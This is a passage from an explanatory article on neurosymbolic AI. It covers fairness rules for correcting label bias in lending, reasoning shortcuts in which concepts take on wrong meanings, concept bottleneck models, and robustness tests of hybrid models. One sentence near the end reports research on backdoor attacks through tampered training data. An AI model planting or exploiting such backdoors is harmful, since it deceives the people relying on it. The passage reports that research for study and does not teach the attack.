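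In ProbLog4Fairness, the network estimates who can repay, and the rules convert that estimate into a prediction of what the officers decided. Training compares only that prediction with the records. If the network estimated that 63.2 percent could repay, the rules would predict approvals for 63.2 × 0.79 = 49.9 percent, which is below the 63.2 percent in the records. Training therefore raises the estimate to 80 percent, where the prediction matches the records. The developer then removes the rules and uses the network's estimate to judge new applicants.

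The method also changes how much the network learns from each rejection. Of every 1,000 applicants from the neighbourhood, officers reject 368, of whom 168 could have repaid. The rules therefore treat a rejection as weak evidence that the applicant would default.

Rules can describe other kinds of bias too. A lender might judge job stability by days worked in the past three years, which misrepresents women who took maternity leave. Suppose a woman's record shows an unstable job, but the record has a 30 percent chance of being misleading. If the network predicts a 50 percent chance that she will repay if her job is unstable and a 90 percent chance if it is stable, the rules combine these into 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 90 = 62 percent.

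Historical bias is more contentious. Discrimination may have lowered people's incomes, so that they do default more often. The system can then use the rules to estimate what would happen without that discrimination. A bank might reasonably use such an estimate to widen access to credit, but it would no longer be predicting who will actually repay.

### Tests against known answers

Adriaensen and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic datasets of 10,000 records, to which they had added known amounts of each kind of bias. They compared it with a network trained on the biased data, one trained on the unbiased data, and three common corrections: leaving out the protected attribute, changing some labels before training, and adjusting the finished model's decisions to achieve demographic parity.

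With the correct bias rates in its rules, ProbLog4Fairness came close to the network trained on unbiased data in both accuracy and the gap between groups. The other corrections usually reduced the gap but were less accurate. The difference between the methods was clearest when the groups' true base rates differed. The other corrections pushed the gap towards zero, while ProbLog4Fairness removed only the part caused by bias. Reweighting, which Amsterdam used, also cannot separate differences caused by bias from real ones.

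A second test used records of 856 students. In an earlier study, Lenders and Calders had primed people to be biased against boys, then asked them to predict which of the students would pass an exam. Adriaensen and colleagues trained models on these biased predictions and tested the models against the real results, using the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. ProbLog4Fairness scored higher than the other corrections and came close to the true gap between boys and girls, but it did not match a network trained on the real results.

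When the researchers checked the models against the biased predictions instead, the other corrections appeared to do better. An organisation that has only biased records to test against could therefore reject the best method.

The third test used photographs of celebrities, labelled by whether the person's mouth was slightly open. A network trained on corrected labels had an F1 score 10.18 percent higher than one trained on the original, inconsistent labels. ProbLog4Fairness achieved part of that gain using the original labels. It did much better with rules for three features linked to labelling errors (smiling, blurriness and high cheekbones) than with a rule for only one. This is evidence that the method works on images, but it doesn't show that the method makes decisions about people fairer, because detecting an open mouth doesn't involve a decision like whether to grant a loan.

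### Where the 21 percent comes from

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the bias rates or could estimate them from correct answers. A lender usually has neither the rates nor the correct answers. It also can't reliably learn the rates from its records while training the network, because many explanations fit the records equally well.

| Would repay | Wrongly rejected, out of those who would repay | Approvals in the records |
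|---|---|---|
| 63.2% | 0% | 63.2% |
| 70.2% | 10% | 63.2% |
| 80.0% | 21% | 63.2% |
| 90.3% | 30% | 63.2% |

The officers are unbiased in the first row and reject almost a third of the good borrowers in the last. More records of the same kind would not show which row is correct, because every row predicts the same approvals. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore exclude this kind of joint learning, since the network it produced might still be biased. The lender could choose a row by assuming that people in poor neighbourhoods repay as often as everyone else, but the choice would then depend on whether that assumption is true.

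The alternative is to collect some correct answers. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that a sample of 184 people from the affected group who deserved a favourable decision is enough to estimate the bias rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. They found that small errors in the rate did little harm in a synthetic test where the true rate was 30 percent.

But a 10-point error matters in the loan example. If the lender estimated the rate at 11 or 31 percent instead of 21, it would conclude that 71 or 92 percent of the group, respectively, could repay. The calculation is cautious, and the typical margin with 184 people would be nearer 6 points, but that still leaves a range from about 74 to 87 percent. To find those 184 people, the lender would also have to lend to applicants it would normally refuse and wait to see who repaid.

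Even so, critics can challenge a written rate more easily than a hidden one. They can ask where the 21 percent came from, demand evidence and test what happens at 10 percent. Someone who thinks that arrest records reflect biased policing could write that belief into a model of reoffending, and a court could hear arguments about the rate. The rule explains how the records came about, not why the network gave a particular defendant a certain score. That may be the more useful explanation for fairness, provided someone can check whether it is true.

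### Encouraging a rule and enforcing it

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between encouraging a system to comply with a rule and enforcing compliance. A penalty in training only encourages compliance. The network can still trade some fairness for accuracy, and nothing guarantees how it will treat the next applicant. Supporters sometimes suggest that logical rules make a system fair by design. Heilmann and colleagues write that neurosymbolic constraints are "often guaranteed to be satisfied", although their own method only raises the degree to which the network satisfies them.

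The LTN experiments show how easily that trade-off can shift. Heilmann and colleagues doubled the weight of the accuracy rules on COMPAS data divided by race and age, without rewriting the fairness rule. The average difference between real and counterfactual predictions rose from 0.079 to 0.114, and for the worst-off subgroup it rose from 0.131 to 0.269. Accuracy hardly changed.

Enforcing a rule requires a separate program that checks each output and blocks or repairs any that breaks it. A lender could run every application twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, and send it to a loan officer if the results differed. This would guarantee that the recorded sex alone never decided an automated application. It would not help the women refused by the hypothetical lender that rewarded an unbroken employment record, because that lender's model never used sex and would always pass the check.

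Kestel and Kern also suggest logical neural networks, which build rules into the network's structure so that the rules always hold. They knew of nobody who had used one to reduce bias.

Some kinds of fairness cannot be checked one decision at a time. Demographic parity compares approval rates between groups, so a single refusal neither satisfies nor violates it. A lending program could keep a running count and approve extra women whenever their approval rate fell behind, but two women with identical applications might then get different answers because of who had applied before them. Equal false positive rates are even harder to enforce, since the lender does not know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

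Counterfactual fairness can be checked for each person, but the counterfactual rests on someone's causal assumptions. Marra and colleagues likewise point out that guarantees in general hold only relative to the formal rule and the assumptions behind it, including that the network's symbols mean what the developer intended. Kestel and Kern credit ProbLog4Fairness with "provable guarantees", and its logic applies the stated bias rate exactly, even if that rate is wrong. If officers had wrongly rejected 10 percent of good borrowers and the developer had written 21, the network would learn that 80 percent of the neighbourhood could repay when only 70 percent could. The lender would then offer loans to people who were likely to default.

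## Whether neurosymbolic systems are transparent and robust in practice

Fairness rules are a recent use of neurosymbolic systems, whose older and broader promise is that adding logic will make neural networks easier to understand and harder to break. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) note that deep learning is often criticized as brittle, hard to explain, and too demanding of data and computing power. They present neurosymbolic computing as a way to combine robust learning with reasoning and explainability. For example, a network that learns to add from examples may fail on numbers it has never seen, while a written rule for addition is exact for all of them.

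The gains in explainability have been modest. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) rated 191 studies on two criteria: whether people can read what passes from the network to the logic, and whether they can follow how the system reaches its answer. They rated 74 studies low, 110 medium-low, three medium, one medium-high and three high. A typical low-rated system predicts missing links in a database of facts, but turns every fact into a long list of numbers before reasoning about it. The three high-rated studies all used logical neural networks, in which each artificial neuron stands for part of a logical formula.

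Zhang and Sheng conclude that the results are "less evident than imagined". They rated each design by their own judgement and did not test whether people understood the systems. Their keyword search, which ended in February 2024, may have missed some studies. Even a high rating would not show that people understand a system, because they can read its symbols easily and still be misled about what the symbols mean.

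### Right answers from wrong concepts

Suppose a self-driving car must stop whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light. A neural network detects which of these are in the camera image, and a written rule turns its output into a decision. Developers usually train such a system only on images paired with correct decisions, because labeling every pedestrian and traffic light is expensive. The network could then learn to confuse pedestrians with red lights.

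| In the image | Network reports | Decision under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go (correct) |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop (correct) |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop (correct) |
| Both | Both | Stop (correct) |

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026). The system obeys its rule and gives the right answers, but its concepts have the wrong meanings. Counting wrong decisions would never reveal the confusion. More images would not help either, because the table already covers every combination.

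But if a passenger asked why the car had stopped for a pedestrian, the system would falsely cite a red light. The confusion also becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network. An ambulance's rule might let it cross red lights in an emergency but not drive at pedestrians. With this network, the ambulance would stop for red lights and drive on when a pedestrian was in the road.

Marra and colleagues give an even simpler example. A network is given images of three handwritten digits, and its only instruction is that the first two must add up to the third. It can always satisfy this rule by labelling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

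Giving the network the correct totals would prevent that, but it might leave other shortcuts. Suppose the training data consist of a 4 and a 5 with the total 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the total 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both totals right.

Reasoning shortcuts are common in research benchmarks, but Marconato and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how often they occur in real applications. They add that an affected system can still be useful if people need only accurate decisions under the original rule. However, a shortcut undermines formal verification, in which software tries to prove that a system has some property. If the concept named "pedestrian" detects something else, a proof that the car always stops for pedestrians does not show that it will stop for real ones.

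### Checking that the rules allow only one meaning

Developers can try to rule out shortcuts before training by checking whether their rules fit only the intended meanings. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, studied how hard this is. In their example, four images show 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The labels for the first and fourth images must add up to 3, as must those for the second and third. If the network has to use each label once, eight ways of labeling the images satisfy these rules, including wrong ones such as 0, 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2, 0.

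Telling the network that the second image is a 1 leaves only two possibilities: the correct labels and 3, 1, 2, 0. (The paper gives four, which is the number if the network may use a label more than once.) Also telling it that the first image is a 0 leaves only the correct labels.

Takemura and colleagues prove that checking for shortcuts is, in general, coNP-complete. One wrong set of labels that satisfies the rules is enough to show that a shortcut exists, and it is easy to verify. But proving that there are no shortcuts can require a search that grows very quickly with the number of concepts. There are 24 ways to assign four labels to four images, more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten, and about 2.4 billion billion ways to assign 20. No known method avoids a long search in every case. Finding the smallest set of extra rules that would eliminate the shortcuts is also hard (NP-hard).

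These results describe the worst cases, and particular sets of rules may be much easier to check. Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that performs the check and tested it on eight kinds of benchmark problem. A second program adds constraints until only the intended meanings remain. Both programs require developers to state the intended meanings, and both work only for systems with explicit rules. Neither checks whether the rules are right.

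### When "stable employment" tracks sex

A hypothetical lender shows what can happen when a rule is incomplete. Its network uses each applicant's whole file, including the name and bank statements, to predict whether the person has stable employment. A written rule approves everyone with stable employment. The lender trains the system on its loan officers' past decisions, without labelling anyone's employment.

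Among people with stable jobs, the officers had refused women who paid for childcare and approved everyone else, including men who paid for it. Under the written rule, the network can match these decisions only by classifying those women as lacking stable employment.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Have a stable job | 60 | 60 |
| Network reports "stable employment" | 60 | 30 |
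| Approved under the rule | 60 | 30 |

The system reproduces every past decision and never breaks its rule, but it gives 30 women a false reason for their refusal. The earlier hypothetical lender that rewarded an unbroken employment record used accurate records, whereas here the concept itself has become partly a measure of sex. The cause also differs from the driving example, where the rule was complete. This rule omits something the officers considered, and training has made the only available concept encode that factor too.

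The readable concept would still help once someone became suspicious. A woman who learned the reason for her refusal could produce her employment contract. An auditor could compare the network's outputs with employers' records and find that it correctly identified all 60 men who had stable jobs but only 30 of the 60 women who did.

In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) found a comparable problem in real models. A concept bottleneck model scores a set of named concepts, then bases its answer on those scores alone. The researchers used about 20,800 photographs of people doing 200 activities, such as frying. A language model proposed the concepts, such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", and a second model scored how well each matched a photograph.

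Their measure of bias amplification compares how well someone could guess a person's gender from the model's answers with how well they could guess it from equally accurate answers whose mistakes are random. Lower values are better.

| | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box network | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Concept model | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| Concept model using only the strongest concepts in each image | 43.4% | 7.8% |
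| Black-box network after adversarial debiasing | 42.8% | 7.2% |
| Strongest-concepts model after adversarial debiasing | 42.7% | 6.3% |

Using readable concepts alone reduced the bias only slightly. The researchers then removed concepts closely associated with gender and retrained the model, but the bias did not fall, apparently because the remaining concepts still contained information about gender. A short list of the main concepts could also mislead readers. The model correctly classified one photograph as frying when it used 332 concepts, but classified it as cooking when it used only the top 25.

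Adversarial debiasing helped more, and it worked best when combined with a concept model, so the readable design contributed something. The results may also be worse than for models with carefully chosen, hand-labelled concepts. Tong and colleagues suggest that concepts written by a language model are less precise than an expert's, so the concept model needs more of them and leaks more information.

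### How hybrids performed under stress

Proponents also claim that hybrids are robust. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, tested this by comparing hybrids with ordinary neural networks, using the same kind of network in both to process images or sound. They built the hybrids with Scallop, a programming language that lets developers include written rules in training.

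The table gives the neural network's result first and the hybrid's second. Attacks are tiny input changes designed to cause mistakes, while corruption is ordinary damage such as blur or fog. Both losses are percentages of the original accuracy. Scallop uses only the most likely lines of reasoning, which in these hybrids meant the top three.

| Task | Accuracy | Lost to attacks | Lost to corruption |
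|---|---|---|---|
| Add two handwritten digits | 98.4% / 98.6% | 8% / 5% | 38% / 20% |
| Add five handwritten digits | 28.3% / 96.3% | 99% / 10% | 58% / 48% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% / 98.1% | 31% / 9% | 28% / 15% |
| Classify animals and vehicles | 77.2% / 71.3% | 97% / 94% | 20% / 19% |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% / 81.8% | 60% / 71% | 30% / 30% |
| Decide whether a path joins two dots | 72.6% / 73.4% | 71% / 99% | Not reported |
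| Recognise spoken words | 86.2% / 84.8% | 66% / 87% | Not reported |

The hybrids did best at arithmetic and counting. In the five-digit addition task, the neural network had to learn addition from examples that rarely had very high or very low totals, while the hybrid was given the rule. The hybrid also needed less data. With 5 percent of the training examples, a hybrid added three digits correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the neural network.

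Few decisions about people follow a rule as certain as addition. The test with animals and vehicles is a closer comparison, because its rules connected everyday concepts such as "has wheels" and "is mammal". The hybrid was less accurate than the neural network on that test, and the gap widened with 5 percent of the data, when the hybrid scored 30 percent and the neural network 41. Corrupting the images reduced the hybrid's accuracy by a slightly smaller proportion, but it still classified only about 58 percent of them correctly, compared with 62 percent for the neural network.

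The hybrids were not generally better calibrated either. A well-calibrated model is right about 90 percent of the time when it is 90 percent confident. On the easier digit tasks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about the same for hybrids and neural networks. On spoken words, the gap was 8.4 points for the hybrid in the table and 4.7 for the neural network. The hybrid had a large advantage only in adding five digits, where the neural network mostly failed.

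Richards and colleagues compared groups of users only on spoken words. They measured the difference in accuracy between speakers from groups that were common in the training data and those from less common groups. The difference was 6.5 percentage points for the neural network. For the hybrids, it was 11.2 points when they considered 3 lines of reasoning, 7.5 with 10, 6.6 with 15 and 2.6 with 20.

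The last hybrid was both more equal and slightly more accurate than the neural network, which the researchers see as a promising sign. But three of the four hybrids were no more equal than the neural network, and the neural network's own gap ranged from 2.4 to 7.0 points depending on how much training data it had, so some of these differences may be due to chance. In further tests with 5, 10 and 25 percent of the data, hybrids had gaps 1 to 2 points smaller each time but were slightly less accurate. The most equal hybrid was also less robust to attack, losing 83 percent of its accuracy compared with 66 percent for the neural network.

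The path task gives a good reason to inspect a model. The hybrid was supposed to identify dots and the connections between them, then use a rule to decide whether a path joined the dots. When the researchers plotted what it had identified, they found the same small pattern in every image, regardless of where the real dots and lines were, except for a single dot that the network switched on or off to give its answer.

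The hybrid was slightly more accurate than the neural network, so anyone choosing on accuracy would have picked it. Plotting its concepts exposed the shortcut, and attacks removed almost all of its accuracy. One task cannot show that shortcuts cause this weakness, but here, as with the pneumonia model, inspection revealed a fault that ordinary testing had missed. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) found that hybrids resisted tampered training data better than neural networks on average, though this depended heavily on how strict the hybrids' rules were.

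### The cost of reliable concepts

The most direct way to prevent shortcuts is to label the concepts. People mark every pedestrian and red light in the training images, and training penalises the network for getting them wrong. Marconato and colleagues report that this prevented shortcuts in several simple benchmarks but not in a driving dataset. In the worst case, people would have to label examples of every combination of concepts, and twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations.

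Developers can reduce the labelling work by labelling only a few typical examples of each concept, or by getting labels from a large AI model, which may make mistakes. They can also train five to ten networks to solve the same task in different ways and compare their outputs. If the outputs differ for pedestrians and red lights but match for green lights, people can concentrate on labelling pedestrians and red lights.

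Labels also require someone to decide what a concept means. The lender would have to decide whether seasonal work counts as stable employment, and how to treat a person on parental leave. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* warns that the choice of concepts encodes cultural and social assumptions that may disadvantage some groups. A network could therefore be unfair even if it matched its labels perfectly.

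People can also correct concepts while a system is in use. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested this on grading osteoarthritis and identifying bird species, and found that correcting the model's mistakes about concepts substantially improved its final answers. In the lender's case, an official could look at a woman's contract, change "stable employment" to yes and apply the rule again. But this takes an official's time for every case, and it works only if people understand the concepts and can check the facts. Correcting a single concept would also do little in a model that uses 332 of them for one photograph. And a correction helps only one applicant unless the lender uses it to retrain the network.

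Developers may be able to add constraints without new labels. For example, a developer could add a rule to the driving system that red and green lights are never on together. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights would then break the rule whenever a pedestrian appeared beside a green light, provided the training images included such scenes. But the developer has to know which constraint is missing, and sometimes there is none to add. The rules of addition, for instance, can't be made stricter without changing what addition means.

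A second task can act as an extra constraint, but it needs its own correct answers. If the network that misread the digits also had to give their product, reading 4 and 5 as 3 and 6 would no longer work, because the product would be 18 instead of 20. The network could still swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3, since order affects neither the sum nor the product, although Marconato and colleagues state that only the correct reading would remain in this example.

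### What an explanation covers

Writing after a 2026 workshop at CNRS, the French national research centre, Marra and colleagues also consider these remedies partial. They think people can typically regard a neurosymbolic system as interpretable by design if its reasoning is simple enough and its symbols mean what people think they mean. Even then, its explanations are faithful only to the symbolic part, so the lender's system could not show why the network had reported no stable employment.

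They value explanations for diagnosing failures, improving systems and deciding when to rely on them. But they write that explanations may be "an optional capability rather than a necessity" where people already trust a model enough. This is close to Durán and Jongsma's view of medical AI, and whether it holds depends on why people trust the model. The lender's system matched every past decision, so anyone who trusted it for its accuracy would have trusted it to keep refusing the same women.
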